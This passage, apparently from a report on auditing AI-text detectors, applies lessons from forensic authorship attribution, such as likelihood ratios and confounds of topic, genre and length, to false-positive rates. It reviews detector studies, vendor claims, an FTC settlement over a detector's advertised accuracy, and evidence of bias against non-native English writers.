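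The slipper rule, that a mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, holds for tests that nearly every genuine case passes and many others pass too. Good AI detectors rarely flag human writing but miss a fair amount of AI writing, so a flag is stronger evidence of AI writing than a pass is of human writing. Which result deserves more trust depends on a test's two error rates, and nobody had measured those rates for Foster's method.

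### When topic passes for style

The Elegy would have been hard to attribute even with fairly chosen tests. Shakespeare left no other elegy, and most of his surviving work is drama, so any comparison mixes differences between authors with differences between kinds of writing. In Craig's collection, every play was closer to Shakespeare's usual rate for the word "come" than any poem was, including Shakespeare's own poems, since characters on stage often tell each other to come. Craig also counted "could" twelve times in the Elegy, where Shakespeare's usual rate predicts two or three. Elegies by other poets also depart from his rate, so the difference may reflect the genre rather than the author.

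Nini and colleagues report an experiment that measures how much damage such a mismatch can do. Their co-author Halvani ran the impostors method on chat logs and changed only the genre of the impostor texts.

| Impostor texts | Accuracy on chat logs |
|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.92 |
| Blogs | 0.74 |
| Business emails or academic articles | 0.54 |

Guessing would score about 0.50. The score probably collapsed because two chat logs resemble each other more than either resembles an academic article, whoever wrote them. With articles as the impostors, the suspect's chat log is almost always the closer match to the disputed one, so an innocent suspect would look guilty just for having written chat messages.

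Topic causes a similar error. Many methods count short strings of letters, and Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th". It occurs in "if the" and "of the", which reflect grammar, but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy", which reflect topic. If the suspect and the unknown author both write about grief therapy, the count goes up for both, and the program treats this as evidence that one person wrote both texts. A review of data from PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, found this kind of bias in the 2014 and 2015 contests, and the organisers took account of it from 2020. In another test, on pairs of texts from different domains, methods relying on raw letter strings did no better than chance.

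One remedy is to hide the topic, as the program POSNoise does by replacing most content words with their part of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". This clearly improves results when the texts come from different domains but often worsens them when the texts share a domain, which suggests that some of the accuracy in same-domain tests came from recognising topics. An evaluation that keeps genre and topic constant can therefore produce a good error rate for a method that relies partly on topic instead of writing style.

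### What a forensic expert should report

Forensic scientists mostly agree that an expert should present this kind of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect wrote the text, divided by its probability if somebody else did. Suppose a given degree of similarity turns up in 60% of pairs of texts by the same author and in 3% of pairs by different authors. The ratio is 20, so the evidence is twenty times as probable if the suspect is the author. The probability that the suspect is the author also depends on everything else the court knows, so a ratio of 20 doesn't mean that probability is 95%.

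In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues list organizations that support the likelihood-ratio approach, including the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales. They add that an expert who states outright who wrote a text oversteps their role, because that decision belongs to the judge or jury.

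Most programs produce a similarity score, and turning it into a ratio takes several steps. The analyst collects pairs of texts whose authorship is known, some by one person and some by two, and scores them all. A statistical model then learns how the scores relate to the answers:

log of the likelihood ratio = a + b × score

The analyst applies the fitted a and b to the score in the actual case. (Forensic scientists call this conversion "calibration" too, but it differs from setting a detector's threshold.) Finally, the analyst checks the system on pairs not used to fit the model.

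The pairs should resemble the case in genre, length, dialect and whatever else might affect the score. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) point out in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that nobody has defined how close the resemblance must be. The expert has to decide, and the other side's expert can challenge that decision. For a threatening letter, there may be hardly any comparable texts.

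The conversion matters because raw scores can greatly overstate the evidence. Barlow and colleagues worked with LambdaG, a program whose raw score is already in the form of a log-likelihood ratio. Read literally, a score of 4 would mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect is the author than if someone else is. Many scores fell between 50 and 100, and the most extreme passed 3,300. The program counts each word as new evidence, but a writer who likes a construction will keep using it, and the tenth use adds little to the first. This also makes the score easy to manipulate. Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife in writing, noticed that she liked semicolons and used even more of them than she did, and each one would have raised the raw score.

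The standard measure of how good the ratios are is the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Each test pair incurs a penalty that grows as its ratio points more strongly to the wrong answer:

- for a pair by the same author: log₂(1 + 1/ratio)
- for a pair by different authors: log₂(1 + ratio)

The cost is the average penalty for same-author pairs and the average for different-author pairs, added together and halved. A perfect system has a cost of 0, and a useless system that always reports a ratio of 1 has a cost of 1. A court would be better off without a system whose cost is above 1. If two texts are by different people, a ratio of 1/100 is right and gets a penalty of 0.014, while a ratio of 100 is wrong and gets a penalty of 6.7. One confident mistake can therefore outweigh many good answers, which seems right for evidence that could convict somebody.

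Ghatpande and colleagues tested a combination of methods on 2,287 Japanese bloggers, with two posts of about 1,000 characters from each. Barlow and colleagues tested LambdaG on English texts of many kinds, with the conversion fitted in the standard way. Some of their results:

| Texts | Cost |
|---|---|
| English chat logs | 0.219 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 |
| Japanese blogs | 0.325 |
| Work emails (Enron) | 0.518 |
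| Newspaper articles | 0.808 |
| Academic papers | 0.888 |

The Japanese figure comes from a different system, so it isn't directly comparable. In the English rows, LambdaG ranges from useful to almost worthless depending on the kind of text, which a single figure would hide. The ranking makes some sense, since academic papers follow strict conventions that leave writers less room to differ.

When the Japanese system's threshold is set so that it wrongly matches different authors as often as it fails to match the same author, both error rates are 9.3%. The largest likelihood ratio that wrongly favoured a shared author was about 65, and the largest that correctly did so was 10^28. Ghatpande and colleagues call the second figure implausible because it exceeds the usual figures for DNA, and they take it as a sign that the system is unstable.

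Fitting the conversion can also go wrong. When Barlow and colleagues fitted it on only 40 pairs of emails, the cost sometimes rose above 1. They propose skipping the fitting and multiplying the raw score by the share of words that occur only once in the text, which shrinks the scores of repetitive texts. This did better than the standard conversion in about 45% of tests and brought the cost for academic papers down to 0.777. They can't yet prove why it works.

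### What carries over to AI detection

The error rates from authorship attribution don't apply to AI detection. Telling one blogger from another is harder than telling a blogger from an unedited language model, and the best current detectors wrongly flag far less than 9.3% of unedited human writing. Shakespeare scholars also can't get another elegy from him, whereas a detector's developers can have a model write as much text as they want, on any subject and at any length. Pangram's developers did this when they matched their human training texts with AI "mirrors".

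The confounds carry over, because matching human and AI texts in training doesn't help with kinds of writing missing from the training set. An auditor who screens grant applications should measure false positives on old grant applications, ideally from the same funder, since a rate from news articles may be as misleading as academic impostors were for chat logs. Text length also matters. Elliott and Valenza (2002), in *So Much Hardball, So Little of It over the Plate*, kept 51 tests for whole plays of about 20,000 words, but only 14 worked on 3,000-word passages of verse. Longer texts average out more of the random variation, so a detector's error rate on full papers doesn't establish its error rate on one paragraph.

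Foster's mistake is also easy to repeat with AI detectors. Someone who suspects an author can run the manuscript through four detectors and report the one that flags it, or try different excerpts until one scores high. Even if every detector had a low published false-positive rate, the whole procedure would have a higher one that nobody has measured. As with the definition of AI use, the auditor should choose the detector, threshold and passage before scoring the text.

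A detector's score, like a raw LambdaG score of 50, can't be taken at face value. A score of 0.99 doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that a model wrote the text. A flag can have a likelihood ratio, but someone has to calculate it from error rates on similar texts. US courts would expect those error rates, and Mikros notes that federal judges also ask whether others can test a technique, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether there are standards for applying it.

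Authorship attribution assumes that each person has a distinctive way of writing that shows up across their texts, and this assumption is the main thing that doesn't carry over to AI-text detection. Investigators linked the Unabomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski partly because twelve expressions, among them "at any rate" and "presumably", appeared together in both the manifesto and his other writings. People pick up such habits over a lifetime and don't lose them all at once.

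"AI" has no fixed body of known writing to compare a disputed text with. The term covers many models from competing companies, which replace them every few months, and each model can write in a different style on request. Models do leave traces, and Mikros found that GPT-4o's imitations of a literary author grouped together and stayed separate from the author's real work. But a trace like that belongs to one model under one set of instructions, and the gap between model and human writing may be closing. A study of Japanese texts found that OpenAI's later o1 model wrote more like a person than GPT-4o did. A detector trained on last year's models may therefore be relying on traces that current models no longer leave.

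A detector's human class is even less like a single author than its AI class, because it includes novelists, chemists, schoolchildren and people writing in their third language. In a forensic case, the analyst can at least describe the people who might have written a letter and collect writing from people like them. A detector's average false-positive rate across all human writers can be very low while the rate for one group is high, and nobody will know unless they test that group separately.

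## Measuring false positives on text known to be human

An auditor can find out how often a detector wrongly flags a group of writers by running it on texts that those writers certainly wrote themselves. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect control texts that resemble the texts under audit in genre, length, source and writers.
2. Write down the detector's version and which of its labels count as a flag.
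3. Prepare the control texts exactly as you will prepare the audited ones, and score them all.
4. Divide the number of flags by the number of texts.
5. Compute an interval around that rate, because a small sample can easily contain none of the rare errors.

The difficulty lies mostly in finding suitable texts and in reading a count of zero correctly.

### Choosing the control texts

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* takes its control pages from 30 snapshots of the web collected by the archive Common Crawl before January 2022. It samples them in the same way as the later pages whose AI content it measures. A few of the old pages may contain text from early language models. Counting those as false positives would make the detector look slightly worse than it is and the estimate of AI use slightly too low.

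It mattered that the control pages came from the same population as the pages being studied, because the detector's false positive rate was much higher on them than on a benchmark. The researchers had set the threshold of their free detector, an open model from Pangram, so that it flagged 1% of the benchmark's human texts. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only control pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The flags also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates rather than prose. The ranking of detectors depended on the kind of site. The open Pangram model wrongly flagged more .com pages than Binoculars did (5.2% against 3.0%) but fewer .edu pages (2.2% against 4.9%).

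Old public text may be in the detector's training data, which can make the detector look better than it is. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that the open model's apparent sensitivity to fully AI-generated English was 89.9% with a benchmark that overlapped with its training data and 72.5% without it. Private documents, such as a funder's old grant applications, are safer if the auditor is allowed to send them to an outside company.

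Failing to clean texts before scoring them can also produce flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that stripping leftover formatting, headers and essay questions before the final scoring changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to not AI. An auditor who cleaned the control texts but not the audited ones could mistake the effect of cleaning for AI use.

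### What zero errors can prove

Epoch AI's test, in which Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, doesn't show that their false-positive rate is zero. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of human texts, and the errors are independent of one another. The chance that it flags none of n texts is

(1 − p)^n

With p at 0.6% and n at 495, this chance is about 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty, so 0.6% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Solving for p gives a general formula:

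upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

If a detector flags none of n human-written texts, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 texts with no flags. An auditor should plan for more, because a detector with a true rate of 0.05% would flag none of 3,000 texts only 22% of the time. With one flag, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 4,700 texts.

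Before auditing the web pages that four AI search tools cite, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts from a public benchmark, and neither detector flagged any. They describe this as relatively consistent with the vendors' figure of roughly 1 in 10,000, but 200 texts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 1.5%, which is 150 times higher. The test was still large enough for their purpose. Pangram flagged 3,056 of the 19,154 pages they could read, and even a 1.5% rate would explain fewer than 290 of those flags.

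The formula assumes independent errors, and Epoch AI's passages weren't fully independent. They came from 99 authors, five from each and sometimes more than one from the same work. If a detector misjudges one passage because of its author's style, it will probably misjudge others by the same person. In the extreme case, where all five passages always get the same verdict, the test has only 99 independent units and the upper limit rises to 3%. A standard correction covers the cases in between:

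effective number of texts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of texts per author, and r is the correlation between errors on texts by the same author. If r were 0.5, the 495 passages would give only as much information as 165 independent ones, and the upper limit would be 1.8%. Taking one text from each of many authors avoids the problem.

### Epoch AI's test of three detectors

For Epoch AI's human corpus, a coding agent selected well-known authors, split equally among bloggers, short-fiction writers and scientists. It copied passages of about 500 words from work they published before 2022 and checked each one against an archived copy of the source. Epoch then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from prompts of a few words, and another 297 imitating a particular author's style.

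Epoch used the detector versions as of June 2026: Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of May 11 and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2. It took each detector's verdict at the default setting. Pangram and GPTZero can return "Mixed", which Epoch counted as an error on human text and as a miss on AI text. Neither detector returned "Mixed" for any human passage.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
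| **Human passages wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Blogs | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 2 of 165 |
| Fiction | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 16 of 165 |
| Scientific | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 1 of 165 |
| All | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| **AI passages missed, plain prompt** | | | |
| Blogs | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Fiction | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 1 of 99 |
| Scientific | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| All | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
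| **AI passages missed, imitating an author** | | | |
| Blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Scientific | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |
| All | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Originality.ai's overall false-positive rate was 3.8%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2.3% to 5.9%. This average is misleading because the rate was about 10% for fiction and about 1% for everything else. The 16 flagged fiction passages could have come from 16 different authors or as few as four, a difference that would matter to an auditor. Originality.ai also missed the fewest imitations in fiction, so its default threshold may be too low for stories. Blogs showed the opposite pattern, with two people wrongly flagged and 19 imitations missed.

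All three detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a plain prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. Counting "Mixed" as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. An auditor who measures sensitivity only on plainly prompted text will overestimate it, most of all for scientific writing.

Both zeros come from text by well-known writers, who tend to be skilled and whose prose has often been edited. Their writing is also on the open web, where detector makers could have collected it for training. The test is good evidence that Pangram and GPTZero rarely flag professional prose of about 500 words, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate for students, job applicants or people writing in a second language.

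### Error rates by length and genre

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago used a larger and more mixed corpus. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a matching passage for each. They tested the 2025 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with RoBERTa-base, a free detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output.

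With the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.11% and GPTZero flagged 0.71%. Pangram's result puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at 0.15%. RoBERTa-base flagged 95% of the passages, which is a good reason not to use a detector built for the language models of 2019.

The researchers also broke the false-positive rates down by genre:

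| Genre | Texts | Average words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 2.38% | 1.70% | 0.50% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 1.00% | 2.18% | 0.75% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0.50% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 1.00% | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0.13% | 0% |
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0% |

Pangram has some errors in this table, despite having none at a threshold of 0.5, because the table uses a different threshold for each detector and genre. Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold to maximise sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, a criterion known as Youden's J. It gives wrongly flagging a person no more weight than missing an AI text. For Amazon reviews, it put Pangram's threshold at 0.0077, which few auditors would want because a review with a score of 0.01 would count as AI. The researchers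 also chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes every detector look more accurate than it would on new text.

Short texts are harder to judge, and most of the highest false positive rates are on reviews. Jabarian and Imas looked separately at about 160 passages of under 50 words. Among these, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, while GPTZero flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. Neither wrongly flagged any news passages, but there seem to have been only nine, since every miss rate for them is a multiple of one ninth. Zero false positives in nine texts is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. Pangram has since stopped scoring texts under 50 words.

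The corpus also shows why an overall average is a poor guide. Half of it is excerpts from novels published before 2000. Some excerpts contain no full stops, which led a readability formula to rate the novels as a whole at school grade 45. Such text has little in common with a grant application or a peer review, yet novels dominate the overall rate. Rates can also differ within fiction. Originality.ai flagged 0.25% of these novel excerpts and about 10% of Epoch AI's fiction passages. The detector's version had changed between the two tests and the thresholds differed, so the texts may not explain the whole gap.

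### Comparing detectors under a policy cap

Scores from different detectors aren't comparable, because a 0.9 from one vendor may be much stronger evidence than a 0.9 from another. Jabarian and Imas propose comparing detectors under a "policy cap", a fixed ceiling on false positives. The auditor calibrates every detector to the same cap on the control texts, then compares how many AI texts each one misses. These are the miss rates for passages by Claude Opus 4:

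| Cap on false positives | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 51.3% | 1.76% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 23.0% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 13.7% | 0.15% |

GPTZero's two miss rates of 100% come from about 14 human passages that evidently scored near 1. Its false-positive rate stayed at 0.71% whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, so its scores must bunch near 0 and 1. No threshold could clear those 14 passages without also clearing the AI texts, so GPTZero could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing. At a 1% cap, it could flag as usual and missed 2.9% of the AI texts.

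The control set of 1,992 texts is too small to test the 0.01% cap, which would allow only 0.2 false positives. In that row, Pangram wrongly flagged one text, a rate of 0.05%, or five times the cap. By the rule of three, showing that a detector meets a 0.01% cap takes about 30,000 human texts with no false positives.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

The admissions-essay study drew its control texts from the same population it audited, which is an advantage. It covered nearly 7,500 applications to one US master's program in public policy, with about five essays each, from six yearly cycles. ChatGPT was not available to applicants in 2020, 2021 or 2022, except on a single day in 2022. Detector makers are also unlikely to have trained on these essays, since applicants send them privately.

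The researchers ran GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 and calculated false-positive rates under several rules for what counts as a flag. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the three control years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one essay wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
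| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Counting "mixed" results as AI raised Pangram's false positive rate per essay at least tenfold. The researchers chose the two rules that kept the average false positive rate per applicant below 1%: GPTZero's "AI" with high confidence (0.8%) and Pangram's "AI" (0.3%).

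The rates per applicant are higher because each applicant has about five chances to be wrongly flagged. If the errors fell on essays at random, the share of applicants with at least one flag would be

1 − (1 − rate per essay)^5

In 2022 Pangram's false positive rate per essay was 2.8% with "mixed" included, so the formula predicts that 13% of applicants would be wrongly suspected. The actual figure was 11.9%. The other years are similarly close, which suggests that the errors were only slightly concentrated on particular writers. That is good for fairness, but it also means that each additional essay checked increases the risk to an honest applicant. A program that screened 1,000 honest applicants under this rule would wrongly suspect between 63 and 119 of them. An auditor judging people should therefore report the rate per person, because the rate per essay is enough only for estimating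 the share of AI-written essays.

The 2022 essays may not be perfect controls. ChatGPT came out on November 30, one day before the application deadline, and the researchers reasonably assume that hardly anyone used it. But the share of applicants whom Pangram flagged as "AI" or "mixed" rose from 7.2% in 2021 to 11.9% in 2022, more than chance would easily explain. The share flagged as "AI" alone barely changed. Some applicants may already have been using other writing tools, or the essays may have changed in some other way. An auditor with enough older text could leave out the last year before ChatGPT.

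### What vendors claim

The false-positive rate Pangram advertises has fallen. In 2024, Pangram's *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* gave a rate of 0.19% on almost 2,000 documents, or at most four errors. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* says "it depends" but puts the overall rate at approximately 1 in 10,000. Pangram claims that Pangram 4 makes one mistake per 24,000 documents, according to a 2026 article in The Decoder, a news site that covers AI.

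Outside tests of Pangram give these upper limits at 95% confidence:

| Test | Pangram's false positives | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos, benchmark texts | 0 of 200 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI, well-known authors | 0 of 495 | 0.6% (3% if counted by author) |
| Jabarian and Imas, six genres, threshold 0.5 | 0 of 1,992 | 0.15% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, old web pages | 2 of 20,100 | 0.03% |

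The web-page test used Pangram 4 and counted "mixed" verdicts as flags. Its two false positives give a rate of almost exactly 1 in 10,000, but two are too few to distinguish that rate from the newer claim of 1 in 24,000. Confirming that claim would take about 72,000 control texts without a false positive. None of these results contradicts the company's claims, and neither does an earlier test that flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts.

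The admissions essays fit the claim less well. On average, Pangram wrongly labeled at least one essay "AI" for 0.3% of applicants. With five essays each, that is at least 0.06% of essays, or about 1 in 1,700, roughly six times the company's overall figure. The test used an older version, 3.1, so Pangram 4 might do better. Still, a vendor's average depends on the mix of texts the vendor chose, so a university can't tell from it how often the detector would flag its own applicants.

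Vendors also quote independent research selectively. Pangram's page on third-party evaluations quotes Jabarian and Imas on two rivals' weak results at the strictest cap on false positives. It omits the rest of the sentence, which says that both rivals do much better at a 1% cap.

Karr and colleagues compare the vendors' claims of false-positive rates below 1% with how often the detectors flagged recent and AI-refined abstracts. The fair comparison is with the study's untouched abstracts from 2013–2015, and neither detector flagged any of those.

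The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, a company that sold tools for marketing copy, over its advertising of an AI-text detector. Workado claimed the detector was "98.3%" accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. On non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests on marketing copy.

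In the FTC's complaint, 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, but the agency's April 2025 announcement gave the 53% as its accuracy, and an official compared it to a coin toss. If the 53.2% came from the same test as the 74.5% accuracy figure, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector would have flagged only about 4% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. Accuracy combines both error rates and depends on the mix of texts, so an auditor can't calculate the false-positive rate from it without knowing the sensitivity and the mix.

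The case ended in a settlement, which the FTC approved 3–0. Workado may no longer advertise how well a detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), this evidence must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", and the company must post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. The order binds only Workado, so a buyer of any other detector still has to ask which texts the advertised figure came from, how many there were, and which version the vendor tested.

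## Checking for bias against non-native writers

Most of the worry about unfair flags goes back to a small experiment from the spring of 2023. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on two sets of human-written essays. The first was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The second was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays (19.8%) were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

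The 61% figure is still in use. Anh Do, who runs an education-technology company, quotes it in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a 2026 post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. Do concludes that detectors do worst on students who learned English later. That is a fair description of the detectors of 2023, but an auditor can't assume it holds for the ones on sale now.

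The experiment also had weaknesses, some of which Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups differed in more than their first language, since one was young teenagers writing for school and the other was people practising for a university entrance exam. According to Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, every TOEFL essay was under 150 words, and OpenAI had warned that its classifier was very unreliable on texts that short. The sample of 91 essays was large enough to show that the gap between these two sets was real, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from first language.

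### Narrow vocabulary and frequent mistakes

Liang and colleagues attribute the bias to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language tend to have smaller vocabularies and use more common words, which are easier to predict. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of AI will then flag their writing. James Zou, one of the researchers, explained in Optics & Photonics News that detectors are more likely to classify text with fancier words as human.

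Some evidence supports this. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had clearly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. The researchers also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by the ICLR 2023 conference, all submitted before ChatGPT came out. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the papers' review scores.

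Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT change the words in both sets of essays. When it gave the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and all seven detectors agreed on only one essay. When it simplified the American essays to sound like a non-native speaker's, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. (These numbers come from the preprint, whose starting rates differ from the published ones by about a tenth of a point.)

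Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, objects that the researchers still called the essays human after ChatGPT had edited them. Emi works at Pangram, but the objection is reasonable. It weakens the American half of the experiment, because detectors that flagged the simplified essays may have been picking up ChatGPT's wording. But it makes the TOEFL half stronger evidence against the detectors. They flagged fewer of those essays after ChatGPT had edited them, so they were mostly responding to how unusual the words were.

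Writing in a second language can also raise perplexity. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model than GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of Czech essays by learners and native speakers, and of Liang's two sets of English essays. The table gives the average log-perplexity (higher means more surprising), which the researchers call entropy.

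| Essays | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English: TOEFL essays and US eighth-graders | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| Czech: learners and schoolchildren (450 each) | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech: advanced learners and pupils aged 16–18 (29 each) | 2.97 | 2.85 |

The English row agrees with Liang and colleagues, but in Czech the learners' essays had higher perplexity. With 450 essays in each group, that difference is much too large to be chance, though for the 29 advanced essays it could be. Al Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes. A language model assigns a low probability to a misspelt word or a wrong ending, so mistakes raise perplexity, while a small vocabulary lowers it. Czech has more complicated word forms than English, and in these essays the mistakes had the larger effect.

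Learners' log-perplexity also fell as they got better, from 3.48 to 2.97. A perplexity-based detector may therefore be most likely to flag careful non-native writers with good grammar and a plain vocabulary, a description that fits many researchers. The same effect may have inflated the gap Liang found, because thirteen-year-olds make many mistakes in their own language, which would make their essays look more human.

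### Three detectors in Czech

Al Ali and colleagues also tested whether detectors wrongly flag Czech learners more often than native speakers. They trained two detectors on newspapers, magazines and books, paired with texts by GPT-4o. One was naive Bayes, a simple method that looks only at which words occur and how often, and the other was a neural classifier built on the Czech language model RobeCzech. The third was Plagramme, a commercial product. These are the shares of human texts that each one flagged:

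| Texts | Naive Bayes | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Schoolchildren | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Advanced learners | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Pupils aged 16–18 | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–21 | 80.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

The researchers conclude that none of the three detectors had a systematic bias against non-native speakers. The table rules out a gap like the one Liang and colleagues found, but it could easily have missed a small one. They ran Plagramme on only 100 texts from each of the larger sets, so its rates for learners and schoolchildren are based on two flags and one flag, respectively. Two flags in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. RobeCzech flagged so many people in every group that its lack of bias is little reassurance.

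The largest difference in the table is between kinds of writing and is unrelated to first language. Naive Bayes flagged four-fifths of the thesis abstracts, which students wrote before ChatGPT existed, but under a tenth of the learners' essays. Its training data included no abstracts, and other detectors also have trouble with formal writing.

Within sets of texts that were all human or all AI, these detectors' scores correlated only very weakly with the texts' log-perplexity (0.2 or less in absolute value, averaged over the sets). Al Ali and colleagues take this to mean that a detector can work without relying on perplexity, and so without the flaw that Liang and colleagues described.

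*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that trained classifiers, like perplexity methods, mostly detect how typical a text is. As evidence, it reports that a simple classifier reading a language model's existing internal representations matched or beat Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings. It also presents an impossibility result that neither changing the training nor correcting each text's score afterwards can remove the bias, because the detector bases its decision on the same property that disadvantages people whose writing sounds typical.

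If that is right, a detector can't remove the bias completely without getting worse at detection. The bias can be small, though, because a detector that separates human from AI text by a wide margin can give learners slightly higher scores and still flag almost none of them.

### Exam essays

The best-known result against Liang and colleagues comes from a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) summarises the study, which Fauss and Li also worked on. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 essays by test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, all answering the same 50 GRE questions, and trained detectors on measures of language and on GPT-2 perplexity. The best detector was almost 100% accurate on essays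 it hadn't seen, and Jiang and colleagues found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

This is surprising at first, since one of the inputs was the perplexity score that Liang and colleagues blamed for the bias. The likely reason is that the detector was trained on real essays by non-native test takers, about 2,000 by Emi's count. Emi also concludes that enough such writing in the training data largely removes the bias. The language measures probably helped too. In their own work, Zu and colleagues use a set that counts errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Given both perplexity and error counts, a detector can learn that a predictable essay full of mistakes was probably written by a person.

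The result doesn't transfer easily to other audits, because Jiang and colleagues built the detectors for this exam and did not test commercial ones. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains that an exam is an easy case because the questions and time limit are fixed, test takers write under supervision, and the examiners can train detectors on thousands of genuine answers. A journal editor checking a manuscript has none of these advantages.

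Zu and colleagues also tested their own detectors on 1,000 essays from an English proficiency exam, whose takers are presumably mostly non-native. Detectors that combined language measures with perplexity wrongly flagged 14 to 41 of the essays, depending on their training, while fine-tuned neural classifiers wrongly flagged one to nine. These rates are fairly low for short essays, but the researchers don't compare groups of writers and leave fairness to later work.

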